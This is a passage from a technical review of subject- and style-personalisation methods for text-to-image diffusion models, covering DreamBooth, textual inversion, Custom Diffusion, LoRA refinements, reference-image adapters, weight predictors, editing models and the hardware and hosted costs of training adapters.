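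Before training, the identifier should have as little effect on the picture as possible. An English word such as "special" already has an effect that training would first have to undo. A random string such as "xxy5syt00" is not much better, because the tokenizer, which cuts the prompt into the units that the text encoder processes, may split it into single letters that are common in the training data. Ruiz and colleagues instead looked through the tokenizer's vocabulary for rare tokens and converted them back into text. For Imagen, they picked at random from entries 5,000 to 10,000 with three characters or fewer.

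An adapter trained with a rare token also affects the other words in a prompt, because its changed weights process all of them. When a user loads several adapters, one subject's adapter can therefore alter another subject's token. *TARA* (2025) prevents this by using a mask to restrict each adapter to its own token.

### The prior preservation loss

Training on the photographs alone causes two problems. The first is language drift. Because the caption contains the word "dog", training changes what "dog" produces, until the prompt "a dog" yields the owner's dog. The second is a loss of variety. The dog appears mostly in the poses and from the angles in the photographs, especially after long training.

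Ruiz and colleagues address both with a second term in the loss. In the notation used so far, the full loss is

L = E ‖ ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y)) ‖² + λ · E ‖ ε′ − ε_θ(u_s, s, τ(y_c)) ‖²

The first term is the usual loss on the photographs, with y as the caption "a [V] dog". The second is the same loss on pictures that the unmodified base model generates before training, using the caption y_c, "a dog". Here u_s is the latent of one of these generated pictures, mixed with noise ε′ at a random step s. The weight of the second term is λ, and λ = 0 gives ordinary fine-tuning.

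In the original formula, the network estimates the clean picture instead of the noise. The squared error in the clean picture is the squared error in the noise times (1 − ᾱ_t)/ᾱ_t, so the two versions differ only in how much weight they give each noise level.

The base model made the class pictures, so it should already fit them about as well as it can, and the second term hardly changes the weights at the start of training. Its effect grows as the output for "a dog" moves towards the owner's dog. A weight change that affects only the full label adds little to this term, and one that also affects "a dog" adds more.

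The published settings for DreamBooth are three to five photographs of the subject, about 1,000 training steps, a prior-preservation weight of λ = 1 and up to about 1,000 generated pictures of the subject's class. The learning rate is 5 × 10⁻⁶ for Stable Diffusion and 10⁻⁵ for Imagen.

In a test with 15 subjects on Imagen, the extra term clearly reduced drift. Ruiz and colleagues generated random members of the class and measured how closely they resembled the particular subject. The similarity was 0.664 without the term and 0.493 with it. Their variety score rose only from 0.371 to 0.391, and resemblance to the subject fell slightly, from 0.712 to 0.684. The term therefore mostly preserves the meaning of the class word.

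*Noise Consistency Regularization for Improved Subject-Driven Image Synthesis* (2025) argues that the class pictures are redundant, since the base model can already draw the class, and that training on a limited set of them biases the model towards those particular pictures.

Some generators may not need the term. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Text-to-Image Generation with Auto-Regressive Models*, applied the recipe to Lumina-mGPT, a 7-billion-parameter model that builds a picture token by token. They saw no language drift and left the term out. Removing the class noun also made little difference, with DINO similarity of 0.668 without it and 0.671 with it. But they fine-tuned the network for only about 70 steps, after a longer stage that trained just the identifier's vector, and they illustrate the lack of drift with four subjects. The short training could explain the lack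 of drift just as well as the architecture could.

### Textual inversion

Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, leave every weight in the model alone and add a word to its vocabulary. A text encoder begins with a table that holds one vector for each token. Textual inversion adds a row to the table for a made-up word, S*, and trains only that row:

v* = the v that minimises E ‖ ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ_v(y)) ‖²

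Here y is a neutral caption such as "a photo of S*", and τ_v is the text encoder with v as the vector for S*. Training starts from the vector of an ordinary word, such as "cat", and runs for 5,000 steps on three to five pictures. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, v has 768 numbers and takes up about 1.5 KB. A rank-8 update to one large attention matrix has 20,480 numbers.

Textual inversion cannot cause language drift because it changes no weights, so "a cat" produces exactly the pictures it did before. The new word also works in other tools built on the same base model. Gal and colleagues used theirs in an existing program that edits part of a picture.

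"An Image is Worth One Word", the paper that introduced textual inversion, compared learned words with human descriptions. Paid annotators described each object in up to 12 words or up to 30, so that an artist could recreate it. The learned words produced pictures closer to the object. The human descriptions also made the model follow the rest of the prompt less well, possibly because a long description of the object reduces the influence of the words describing the setting.

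However, one vector can only steer a frozen network towards things it can already draw. Gal and colleagues acknowledge that the method often captures the general idea of an object but struggles with precise shapes. Using two or three new words instead of one left resemblance about the same and made the pictures follow prompts less well. Changing the learning rate trades resemblance against following the prompt. The further a vector moves from those of real words, the more detail of the object it captures, but the less well it combines with the rest of the prompt.

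Sun and colleagues found more direct evidence that a single vector is too small. When they trained only the new word on a single example, the loss fell slightly and then levelled off, though a method with enough capacity should be able to memorise one example. The generated pictures had the right colours and textures but included a boot with two tips and a dog with two bodies. DINO similarity rose from 0.601 with the word alone to 0.671 after they also trained the transformer.

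A different experiment on newer diffusion transformers gave a similar result. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) reports an attempt to imitate DreamBooth adapters by adding a fixed vector to the network's internal activations. On FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5, the vectors reproduced a subject's coarse appearance but missed details such as the painted face of a toy cat. With six fictional people, they recovered only part of the adapters' gain in facial similarity. Adding a fixed vector is apparently not enough to teach even a much stronger model a new subject.

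### Custom Diffusion

In *Multi-Concept Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion*, Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2022) introduced Custom Diffusion, which trains a new word vector and a small part of the network. To choose that part, they fine-tuned all of Stable Diffusion on pictures of a moongate, a circular garden gate, and measured how much each layer's weights changed relative to their size. The cross-attention layers changed the most, although they hold only 5% of the parameters. Within those layers, the prompt enters only through the key and value matrices, W_K and W_V, so Custom Diffusion trains only those matrices and the word vector. Together they make up about 3% of the model and take up 75 MB instead of 3 GB.

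Training takes 250 steps with eight pictures per step. The program resizes the photographs at random and adds matching words to the caption, such as "far away" or "close up", so that the object's size doesn't become part of the label. Kumari and colleagues replace the generated class pictures with 200 real ones that have similar captions, taken from LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images.

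That last choice greatly affected how well the customised model still drew other members of the class, as measured by KID. This metric is similar to FID, and lower is again better.

| Extra pictures during training | KID (× 1,000) |
|---|---|
| 200 real pictures | 20.96 |
| Pictures generated by the base model | 34.70 |
| None | 32.64 |
| Base model, no customisation | 22.27 |

By this measure, using generated pictures was no better than using none. The comparison favours real pictures because they and the test set both came from LAION-400M. It measures how closely the output matches real photographs of the class, not whether the class word has drifted to mean the subject. Generated pictures may well keep the word "dog" from drifting while making the dogs look more artificial.

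Because W_K and W_V only convert word vectors into keys and values, learning a concept amounts to giving certain words new outputs. This makes it possible to merge separately trained concepts with a formula, besides training them together. For each matrix, the merged version Ŵ is the one that minimises

‖ Ŵ C_reg − W_0 C_reg ‖ subject to Ŵ C = V

The columns of C are the word vectors from the new concepts' captions, and V holds the separately trained matrices' outputs for those vectors. C_reg contains the words of about 1,000 unrelated captions. The merged matrix gives every new concept the output it learned and changes the outputs for other words as little as possible. The solution takes about two seconds to compute.

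In the multi-concept tests, merging scored almost as well as training the concepts together, at 0.695 against 0.706 for resemblance and 0.800 against 0.801 for following the prompt. Both approaches failed to generate a pet dog and a pet cat in one scene, or a teddy bear next to a toy tortoise. The base model also struggles with such pairs, so a method that changes only the outputs assigned to words has little existing ability to draw on.

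### What each method can learn

The original DreamBooth evaluation compared the method only with textual inversion. Ruiz and colleagues collected 30 subjects (21 objects and 9 pets), wrote 25 prompts for each and generated four pictures per prompt, 3,000 in total. On Stable Diffusion, DINO similarity to the photographs was 0.668 for DreamBooth and 0.569 for textual inversion. Real photographs of the same subject scored 0.774 against each other, which serves as a rough ceiling. DreamBooth also scored higher for following the prompt, at 0.305 against 0.255.

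Ruiz and colleagues also showed 72 people pairs of pictures and asked which better reproduced the subject and which better fitted the prompt. On the subject, 68% of the results favoured DreamBooth, 22% favoured textual inversion and 10% were undecided. On the prompt, the figures were 81%, 12% and 7%. The size of these gaps is uncertain because they ran textual inversion with settings that Gal and colleagues had chosen for an earlier latent diffusion model, which may not suit Stable Diffusion.

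Kumari and colleagues, who used CLIP instead of DINO, got a different result for resemblance, with textual inversion scoring 0.827 and DreamBooth 0.776. Textual inversion was much worse at following the prompt, scoring 0.670 to DreamBooth's 0.781. Human judges rated textual inversion about level with Custom Diffusion for resemblance, but preferred Custom Diffusion 73% of the time for following the prompt. Textual inversion can thus copy the training pictures closely at the expense of the requested scene. Recent work still treats textual inversion as the less faithful method, and *Zero-Shot Personalization of Objects via Textual Inversion* (2026) fine-tunes the cross-attention layers for that reason.

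Training more parameters does not always help. When Kumari and colleagues trained the whole U-Net instead of only part of it, their method scored the same for following the prompt and slightly worse for resemblance (0.748 against 0.775). Judges preferred the version that trained only part of the U-Net, by 55% to 45% for following the prompt and 54% to 46% for resemblance.

*DreamBench++* broke the results down by kind of subject, using 150 reference pictures and nine prompts for each picture. Seven annotators and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can read images, rated the output. The table shows the GPT-4o ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

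| Method | Base model | Animals | People | Objects | Styles | Following the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual inversion | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| DreamBooth | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| DreamBooth with LoRA | Stable Diffusion XL | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.87 |

DreamBooth scored higher than textual inversion on everything except people, where all three methods did badly. Peng and colleagues attribute the low scores to facial details, which affect both human and GPT-4o ratings. The third row does not show that LoRA improves on full fine-tuning, because that row also uses a newer and larger base model. The test was also harder than usual for DreamBooth, which was designed for three to five pictures per subject and here had only one.

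Small differences in DINO scores deserve little weight in any of these studies. Ruiz and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.32 between DINO scores and human preferences, although the correlation for CLIP scores was lower still, at 0.27. According to Peng and colleagues, DINO scores depend more on matching the overall shape and colour than on matching the details.

### Memorising a few pictures

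A perfectly trained network averages over the training pictures that fit its input, so a label with only one picture would produce that photograph every time, whatever the starting noise. With four photographs, the network would reproduce one of the four. Personalisation works because training stops long before the network fits the photographs this closely.

Anything the photographs share becomes part of what the label means. If the dog lies on the same sofa in every picture, the loss does not train the network to separate the dog from the sofa. Ruiz and colleagues found that their model copied the training pictures most often when the prompt described a setting similar to the original one. In other cases the setting changed the subject's appearance, such as the colour of a backpack.

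Ruiz and colleagues trained models of a dog and a backpack on one to five photographs each, and similarity peaked at four photographs for both. It rose from 0.798 with one photograph to 0.876 for the dog, and from 0.494 to 0.604 for the backpack, a less common object. Two subjects are too few for a general rule, but the pattern makes sense if the base model can fill in an ordinary dog more easily than an unusual bag.

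Overfitting also removes behaviour that the user didn't ask to change. Chae and colleagues point out that Stable Diffusion XL often generates a person wearing a backpack when given the prompt "a photo of a backpack". After fine-tuning on a few product-like pictures, the model tends to show a lone backpack, zoomed in, and may keep the photographic texture even when the prompt asks for a drawing. Lv, Xiao and colleagues (2024) add in *Pick-and-Draw* that the usual remedies for overfitting need a lot of tuning and that the best settings may differ between subjects.

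One inexpensive remedy is to write better captions. Chae and colleagues had GPT-4o describe the surroundings in each photograph and say as little as possible about the subject. The model can then associate the sofa with the words that describe it, and the label with only the dog. Gal and colleagues tried a related idea, adding an extra made-up word for each photograph to capture what was particular to it. Sun and colleagues adopted this but found that using the extra words in every caption reduced quality, so they used them in only half of the captions.

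### Subjects and styles

Training a style uses the same loss as training a subject, but with different pictures. They should share brushwork, palette and line while differing in what they depict, whereas pictures of a subject should have only the subject in common. For styles, Gal and colleagues replaced the caption "a photo of S*" with "a painting in the style of S*", and the learned word could then be applied to new scenes. A style set that shows only portraits would presumably teach the model that the style includes faces.

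Learning a style may take more pictures than learning an object, because the content must vary enough for the model to separate it from the style. Kumari and colleagues trained two artists' styles on 13 and 15 images, while four were enough for some objects. They show the results only as examples, so these numbers are a guide to practice, not a tested minimum.

A style should be easier to learn than an object because it does not require an exact shape. In *DreamBench++*, DreamBooth with LoRA scores 0.72 for styles and 0.54 for objects, which is consistent with this. However, the other two methods show no such gap, and raters may also judge styles more leniently because there is no single correct picture to compare them with.

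Drawn characters involve both subject and style, since an illustrator may want to keep a character, keep a style, or create new characters in an existing style. *Few-shot multi-token DreamBooth with LoRa for style-consistent character generation* (2025) uses several tokens instead of one to generate characters in a consistent style.

### Improvements since 2025

Two methods from 2025 deal with overfitting by treating some noise levels differently from others. *T-LoRA* (Soboleva, Alanov and colleagues, 2025) addresses the hardest case, learning a subject from a single picture. The team trained adapters for Stable Diffusion XL on separate ranges of steps, where step 1,000 is pure noise. Adapters trained only on steps 800 to 1,000 quickly copied the picture's pose and background. Those trained on steps 500 to 800 gave richer scenes and good detail but lost the subject's overall shape, and a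 boot came out too short. Those trained on steps 0 to 500 followed prompts best but reproduced the subject worst. This fits how a picture forms, since the layout appears while the grid is still mostly noise.

Dropping the noisiest steps would therefore spoil the subject's proportions. T-LoRA keeps them but lets the adapter use fewer of its directions there. The rank at step t is

r(t) = ⌊(r − r_min) · (T − t) / T⌋ + r_min

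where the brackets mean rounding down. With r = 64, r_min = 32 and T = 1,000, the adapter uses 32 directions at the noisiest step, 48 halfway and all 64 at the end. A special starting point for the matrices keeps the directions distinct, since ordinary LoRA training on Stable Diffusion XL often leaves many of them redundant.

On 25 subjects, T-LoRA matched ordinary LoRA for resemblance (0.900 against 0.901) and followed prompts better (0.256 against 0.232). Ordinary LoRA trained on three pictures had a prompt score of only 0.251. People preferred T-LoRA overall in 67% of comparisons, although 61% thought ordinary LoRA reproduced the subject more accurately. On FLUX.1-dev, with ten subjects at rank 64, the prompt score rose from 0.247 to 0.280. The adapters on that model used nearly all their directions without the special initialisation, so findings about rank on U-Nets may not carry over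 to transformers.

Chae and colleagues' method, APT, measures overfitting during training by comparing the fine-tuned model's loss with the base model's at ten noise levels. At the levels where the fine-tuned model's loss has dropped furthest, APT gives the training pictures less weight and zooms them out or rotates them more often. It also adds a penalty when the fine-tuned model's activations and attention maps move away from the base model's.

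The indicator used by Chae and colleagues rose fastest at the least noisy steps. This seems to contradict Soboleva and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things. Chae and colleagues measured loss on the training photographs, which can fall because the model is learning the subject's texture, as intended. Soboleva and colleagues examined the generated images. Chae and colleagues also attribute copied layouts to the early, noisy steps.

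In one study, 20 participants chose APT 56.1% of the time, DreamBooth 22.8% and a third method 21.1%. Part of APT's advantage comes from the instructions, which asked participants to consider whether each picture kept the base model's general knowledge, the property APT is designed to protect. APT also loses some resemblance. The similarity score was 0.625 for the base model, 0.681 for DreamBooth and 0.660 for APT, so APT's gain over the base model was more than a third smaller than DreamBooth's. Chae and colleagues reply that the score favours close-ups.

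*ReGain* (2026) shows that training on synthetic pictures of a subject, an increasingly common practice, widens the gap between the model's noise estimates with and without the prompt. Classifier-free guidance multiplies that gap, so the result overshoots. ReGain corrects the guidance term at generation time, without retraining. On DreamBooth's 30 subjects, it improved resemblance on Stable Diffusion 1.5, XL and 3.5 while preserving the match to the prompt.

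*Adaptive Subspace Projection for Generative Personalization* (2026) examines FLUX with general-purpose add-ons meant to handle new subjects without full fine-tuning, and finds that a faithful likeness still requires additional training on each subject.

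## Customising from a reference image without training

DreamBooth, textual inversion and Custom Diffusion all require new training for each subject. Since 2023, researchers have built systems that a developer trains once on a large set of pictures, after which a user only has to supply a picture of the subject. The main designs differ in what the developer trains and in whether they produce a file for each new subject.

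| Design | Trained once, in advance | User supplies | File left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference-image encoder | Extra attention matrices for one base model | A picture and a prompt | None |
| Weight predictor | A network that outputs adapter weights | One or a few pictures | An adapter |
| Editing model | The whole generator, on pictures and instructions together | Pictures and an instruction | None |
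| LoRA training, for comparison | Only the base model | Several pictures and a training run | An adapter |

### Feeding a picture into the attention layers

The simplest way to show a generator a picture is to convert the picture into vectors and append them to the word vectors from the prompt. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *IP-Adapter*, argue that this loses much of the picture, because W_K and W_V learned to process text and extract only the features that resemble it. Their adapter gives the picture key and value matrices of its own:

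output = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V + λ · softmax(QK′ᵀ / √d) · V′

The first term is the usual cross-attention to the prompt. K′ and V′ are computed from the reference picture using new matrices that start as copies of W_K and W_V. Both terms use the same queries. λ sets the picture's influence, and λ = 0 gives the base model.

CLIP's image encoder reduces the reference image to a single vector, which a small network expands into four vectors the length of a word vector. Stable Diffusion 1.5 receives these as if they were four extra words. Together they hold 3,072 numbers, less than a fifth of the 16,384 in an image's latent.

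Ye and colleagues trained an adapter with 22 million parameters on about 10 million captioned pictures and left the base model frozen. The adapter worked without retraining on three custom models that others had fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion 1.5. In a test on 5,000 photographs, the adapter's pictures had a CLIP similarity of 0.828 to the reference. A version of Stable Diffusion with all 870 million parameters retrained to accept pictures scored 0.810, and the best earlier adapter scored 0.736. However, they concede that their pictures only resemble the reference in content and style, and that DreamBooth and textual inversion reproduce a specific subject more consistently.

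Passing along more detail makes the results less varied. A variant with 16 vectors stayed closer to the reference but also picked up its layout. *DreamTuner* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the same trade-off, in which strong compression loses the subject's details and weak compression tends to return the reference picture itself. It takes the general appearance from a compressed version and the details from the self-attention layers, where positions in the grid exchange information. The program adds noise to the reference, runs it through the same U-Net, and lets each position in the new picture draw on the reference as well as on its own grid. This step needs no training, although the full system still fine-tunes on each subject. Pick-and-Draw, by Lv and colleagues, can work without any fine-tuning. At each denoising step, it nudges the picture towards features taken from the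 reference, while the unmodified base model supplies the subject's outline.

Faces have received the most attention. *Beyond Facial Consistency* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces a line of methods from IP-Adapter to InstantID, which needs one photograph of a face, and PhotoMaker, which combines several. PuLID is trained to leave the rest of the picture as the base model would have drawn it. These methods mostly ignore clothing and build. When Xiao and colleagues combined a face encoder with one for overall appearance on FLUX.1-dev, the face encoder dominated, and removing it changed the model's noise estimates much more than removing the other. To rebalance them, they trained gates that vary each encoder's strength over the denoising steps.

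### Predicting the adapter

A hypernetwork is a network that outputs the weights of another network. Given a photograph, it can generate a LoRA adapter that would otherwise have to be trained. This is difficult because it has to predict so many values. Even a rank-1 adapter for Stable Diffusion 1.5 has about 386,000 parameters and takes up 1.6 MB.

Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2023), in *HyperDreamBooth*, shrink the adapter by restricting each thin matrix to a fixed set of random directions and training only the coordinates along them. That leaves 150 numbers per layer, about 30,000 in total, which fit in a 120 KB file. They trained the hypernetwork on 15,000 face photographs, using a finished adapter for each photograph as the target. Preparing those adapters took about 50 days of computing on an RTX 3090, according to Shrestha, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning-Free Personalization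 of Text to Image Generation via Hypernetworks*.

HyperDreamBooth predicts an adapter's weights from one photograph. The prediction gets broad traits such as hair colour right but misses fine details, so the system then raises the adapter's rank and fine-tunes it for 40 steps. The whole process takes about 20 seconds, compared with five minutes for DreamBooth. The predicted weights take up 120 KB, and the extra rank presumably makes the finished file larger. With one photograph per person, face-recognition similarity was 0.655 for HyperDreamBooth, 0.631 without the fine-tuning and 0.618 for DreamBooth, which again had fewer photographs than it was designed for.

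Shrestha and colleagues, at Samsung, drop both the prepared adapters and the final tuning. They insert the predicted adapter into the frozen base model and train the hypernetwork on the resulting denoising loss:

L = L_subject + γ · L_prior + μ · ‖h(x)‖²

The first two terms are the DreamBooth loss, and h(x) is the adapter predicted from picture x. The last term penalises large adapters to prevent overfitting. DreamBooth does this by stopping training early, but a predictor isn't trained separately for each subject, so it can't use that method. Without the penalty, the prompt-following score fell from 0.269 to 0.226.

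Hao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LoFA*, predict full-size adapters. They noticed that an adapter changes 50% to 80% of a layer's weights by less than 2%. Their network first predicts which weights will change by more than 2%, then uses that prediction to predict the adapter. Predicting an adapter for Stable Diffusion XL takes 3.7 seconds, compared with an hour for training one. But the team first had to train about 3,100 face adapters as examples.

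Some predictors are public. In December 2025, the open-source project DiffSynth-Studio released *Qwen-Image-i2L*, a set of image-to-LoRA networks that produce ordinary LoRA files for Qwen-Image. The network for styles has 2.4 billion parameters, more than twice as many as Stable Diffusion 1.5's U-Net. It keeps little detail, which helps it copy a style without copying the objects in the picture. Two larger networks, with 15.5 billion parameters between them, also preserve content, and DiffSynth-Studio suggests using their output as a starting point for normal LoRA training. A successor, *Z Image i2L*, concentrates on style. The evidence for both releases consists of example pictures.

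### Editing models

An editing model takes a picture and an instruction such as "put this dog on a beach" and returns a new picture. In their survey *Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2024, since updated), Zhang and Tang name such editing as one of three directions that define the field in 2025 and 2026.

*FLUX.1 Kontext* (2025) describes an editing model from Black Forest Labs. The model encodes the reference image as a latent, splits it into tokens, and puts them in one sequence with the tokens of the instruction and the picture being generated. Each image token has three position coordinates, two for its place in the grid and one that separates the reference from the new picture. Training uses the ordinary rectified-flow loss on the whole sequence. Because the reference tokens come from the autoencoder, the network receives much more detail than four CLIP vectors can hold. The model produces a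 one-megapixel picture in three to five seconds, and a user can edit the result again while keeping the same character.

Attention compares every token with every other, so adding one reference image as large as the output roughly quadruples the computation, and adding six multiplies it by about 49. *Keep The Essentials* (2026) reduces this computation on FLUX.2 [klein] 9B by dropping most reference tokens. In example pictures, objects stayed recognisable with only 10% of the reference tokens, which would cut the multiplier for six references from 49 to about 2.6.

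Following an instruction can conflict with keeping the subject unchanged. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) reports that closed models such as Nano Banana Pro lead at following instructions, while open models often match or beat them at consistency. In one test it cites, which used 613 edits involving movement, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the instructions well but struggled to preserve identity. The survey concludes that no model has satisfactorily resolved this trade-off.

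### Reference images against trained adapters

In 2023, training gave a better likeness. Hua and colleagues measured CLIP similarity to the subject at 0.788 for DreamBooth and 0.726 for ELITE, an encoder method. The two methods followed prompts nearly equally well. Shrestha and colleagues collected newer results on the 30 DreamBooth subjects, some from their own runs and some from earlier papers.

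| Method | Base model | Trains on each subject | Likeness (DINO) | Following the prompt (CLIP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamBooth | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Yes | 0.668 | 0.305 |
| IP-Adapter Plus | Stable Diffusion XL | No | 0.693 | 0.307 |
| Predicted adapter (Shrestha and colleagues) | Stable Diffusion XL | No | 0.739 | 0.293 |
| OminiControl | FLUX | No | 0.627 | 0.322 |
| LatentUnfold | FLUX | No | 0.660 | 0.305 |

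DreamBooth is on the oldest and smallest base model in the table, so the table doesn't show that reference images have overtaken training. Shrestha and colleagues give a fairer comparison, reporting results for four reference-image methods with and without about 100 steps of fine-tuning on each subject. Fine-tuning improved the likeness in every case, raising IP-Adapter Plus from 0.693 to 0.718 and BLIP-Diffusion from 0.594 to 0.670. Prompt-following fell slightly for three of the four. In *DreamBench++*, Peng and colleagues also found that methods that preserved the subject better tended to follow prompts less well.

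Studies disagree on whether predicted adapters or training reproduces faces better. Hao and colleagues report a face similarity of 0.548 for predicted adapters and 0.488 for trained ones, but their trained adapters apparently learned from pictures generated by PhotoMaker, so any errors in those pictures would have limited the likeness. Shrestha and colleagues found the reverse, with face scores of 0.356 for DreamBooth and 0.250 for their predictor, although the predictor scored higher on DINO. Their DreamBooth score was also far below the 0.618 that Ruiz and colleagues had measured on the same collection of faces with a similar recogniser. The quality of the DreamBooth baseline seems to matter more in these studies than the choice of method. Shrestha and colleagues raised their own DreamBooth face score to 0.407 by blending the base model's noise estimates with the personalised model's during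 generation.

For style, the best direct comparison is on video. Across 100 styles, Hao and colleagues measured a style similarity of 0.427 for predicted adapters and 0.419 for trained ones, and the predicted adapters also followed prompts slightly better. The two are effectively tied on similarity, but prediction has the advantage because it takes a few seconds rather than a training run.

None of these tests compares a LoRA trained on a current transformer with the same transformer given reference pictures, which is the choice a user faces in late 2026. The closest evidence comes from *Adaptive Subspace Projection for Generative Personalization*, where general-purpose add-ons for FLUX often missed the details that distinguish one subject from others of its class, such as one terrier from another. Scenes with several subjects are even harder, according to *PSR* (2025). *CopyCat* (2026) recovers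 some of the missing detail without training on each subject. It adds one LoRA, trained in advance for fine detail, to three existing reference-image models, which then reproduced subjects more closely and followed prompts about as well as before.

### What a trained adapter still offers

Depicting a particular person no longer requires a custom model. InstantID or an editing model needs only one photograph and uses the same weights for every person, so the number of people depicted is weak evidence of how many generators are in use. LoRA's advantages are now narrower and depend on which method it is compared with.

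The strongest reason to train an adapter instead is repeatability. An adapter stores what it learns from several photographs, so a user can call up the subject with a word. A single reference may show only a dog's left side, and the model has to invent the right side again for every picture. Models that accept several references reduce this problem, but the user still has to supply them each time. Changing a subject consistently is also awkward. To give a person a beard in every scene with FLUX.1 Kontext, one workaround in *Latent-Identity Tuning in Text-to-Image Personalization Models* (2026) was to edit the reference first and then use the edited picture as the new reference. RunComfy's *AI Toolkit LoRA Training Guides*, a vendor's documentation, recommends training on FLUX.2 mainly to avoid repeated uploads or to preserve identity very strictly. FLUX.2 [klein] accepts reference pictures,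 but Black Forest Labs' *flux2 klein training* still documents LoRA training for characters and styles.

Training also helps with unusual concepts, because an encoder can only pass on features that it has learned to extract. The gain from 100 steps of fine-tuning suggests that this limit affects even ordinary objects. A concept can also be an operation that is hard to put into words, such as a particular way of retouching a photograph. Such operations can now be copied without training on each one, using a LoRA that DiffSynth-Studio released in December 2025. It takes a before-and-after pair and applies the same change to a third picture. *Spanning the Visual Analogy Space with a Weight Basis of LoRAs* (Manor et al., 2026) also addresses edits specified by example.

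For styles, predicting an adapter is useful more for the file it produces than for the training it avoids. DiffSynth-Studio warns that its larger predictor tends to redraw the contents of the input pictures when given too few, so it needs several examples of a style, as training does. Both methods produce an adapter that a user can share, scale and combine with others.

LoRA, IP-Adapter and open editing models can all run on a user's own machine, unlike hosted services. LoRA's advantage over the open editing models is that it takes less computation. FLUX.2 [klein] 9B has about ten times as many parameters as Stable Diffusion 1.5's U-Net and must process the reference tokens for every picture, whereas a merged LoRA adapter adds no computation during generation.

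## Images, hardware, time and money needed

Nearly all the cost of a LoRA adapter comes from making it. In late 2026, the hosted services below charge between $0.50 and $12.80 for 2,000 training steps. A gaming card with 12 GB of memory is enough to train adapters for some current base models at home.

The table combines measurements, published minimums and listed prices. Ruiz and colleagues reported the 2022 training time. The June 2025 rows come from *(LoRA) Fine-Tuning FLUX.1-dev on Consumer Hardware* (2025), a tutorial by Hugging Face, which makes the widely used Diffusers software library for diffusion models. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 Klein Training* gives requirements for training at home. The hosted figures come from Civitai, a website for sharing custom models, and fal, which rents out models that run on its own servers. The Civitai pages are *Flux 2 Klein LoRA training*, *SDXL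 & SD1 LoRA training*, *Flux 1 LoRA training* and *Chroma / ERNIE / Qwen / Z-Image LoRA training*. The fal pages are *krea-2-trainer* and *FLUX 2 Trainer*.

Civitai charges in its own currency, Buzz. The dollar prices assume $5 for 5,000 Buzz, the rate given in *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025). "Late 2026" marks undated documentation and price pages. File sizes in the first four rows assume two bytes per parameter. A dash means the source gives no figure.

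| Method | Base model | Date | Images | VRAM | Training time | File size | Hosted price, 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamBooth, all weights | Stable Diffusion | 2022 | 3–5 | – | 5 min (A100) | 1.8 GB | – |
| Full fine-tuning | FLUX.1-dev | June 2025 | – | about 120 GB (estimate) | – | 24 GB | – |
| LoRA, 16-bit base | FLUX.1-dev | June 2025 | – | 26 GB | – | 9 MB | – |
| LoRA, 4-bit base | FLUX.1-dev | June 2025 | – | 9 GB | 41 min (RTX 4090), about 4 h (T4) | 9 MB | – |
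| LoRA | FLUX.1-dev | late 2026 | 10 | – | 10–30 min hosted | – | $2.00 |
| LoRA | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | late 2026 | 15 | – | 3–10 min hosted, for 4,000 steps | – | $0.50 |
| LoRA | Stable Diffusion XL | late 2026 | 15 | – | 5–15 min hosted | – | $0.50 |
| LoRA | Z-Image (Alibaba) | late 2026 | 10 | – | 2–8 min hosted | – | $1.00 |
| LoRA | FLUX.2 [klein] 4B | late 2026 | 10 | 12 GB | 1–3 h at home, 3–10 min hosted | 10–200 MB | $0.50 |
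| LoRA | FLUX.2 [klein] 9B | late 2026 | 10 | 22 GB | 1–3 h at home, 10–30 min hosted | 10–200 MB | $1.00 |
| LoRA | Qwen-Image | late 2026 | 10 | – | 10–30 min hosted | – | $2.00 |
| LoRA | Krea 2 | late 2026 | – | – | – | – | $5.60 |
| LoRA | FLUX.2 [dev] | late 2026 | – | – | – | – | $12.80 |

The image counts in the hosted rows are the sizes of the sets Civitai used for its timings, not recommendations. Price is only loosely related to the size of the base model. FLUX.2 [klein] 4B has more than four times as many parameters as Stable Diffusion 1.5's U-Net, but Civitai charges the same for both. It charges four times as much for FLUX.1-dev, an older model. Short runs save little money, because the price never falls below 80% of the default.

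### Fitting the model into memory

Full fine-tuning keeps four numbers for every parameter, which take up 16 bytes in 32-bit precision. At that rate, the U-Net of Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 0.9 billion parameters, needs 14.4 GB of memory. A model with 12 billion parameters, about the size of FLUX.1-dev, needs 192 GB, while the largest current gaming cards have 32 GB.

The next table repeats the sum for cheaper arrangements. It leaves out activations, the adapter itself and the text encoder.

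| What is in memory | 0.9 billion parameters | 12 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, 32-bit | 14.4 GB | 192 GB |
| Full fine-tuning, 16-bit | 7.2 GB | 96 GB |
| Frozen base, 32-bit | 3.6 GB | 48 GB |
| Frozen base, 16-bit | 1.8 GB | 24 GB |
| Frozen base, 8-bit | 0.9 GB | 12 GB |
| Frozen base, 4-bit | 0.45 GB | 6 GB |

Freezing the base model cuts the total memory to a quarter, and the adapter adds little. Hugging Face's rank-4 adapter for FLUX.1-dev has 4.67 million parameters, which take 75 MB at 16 bytes each.

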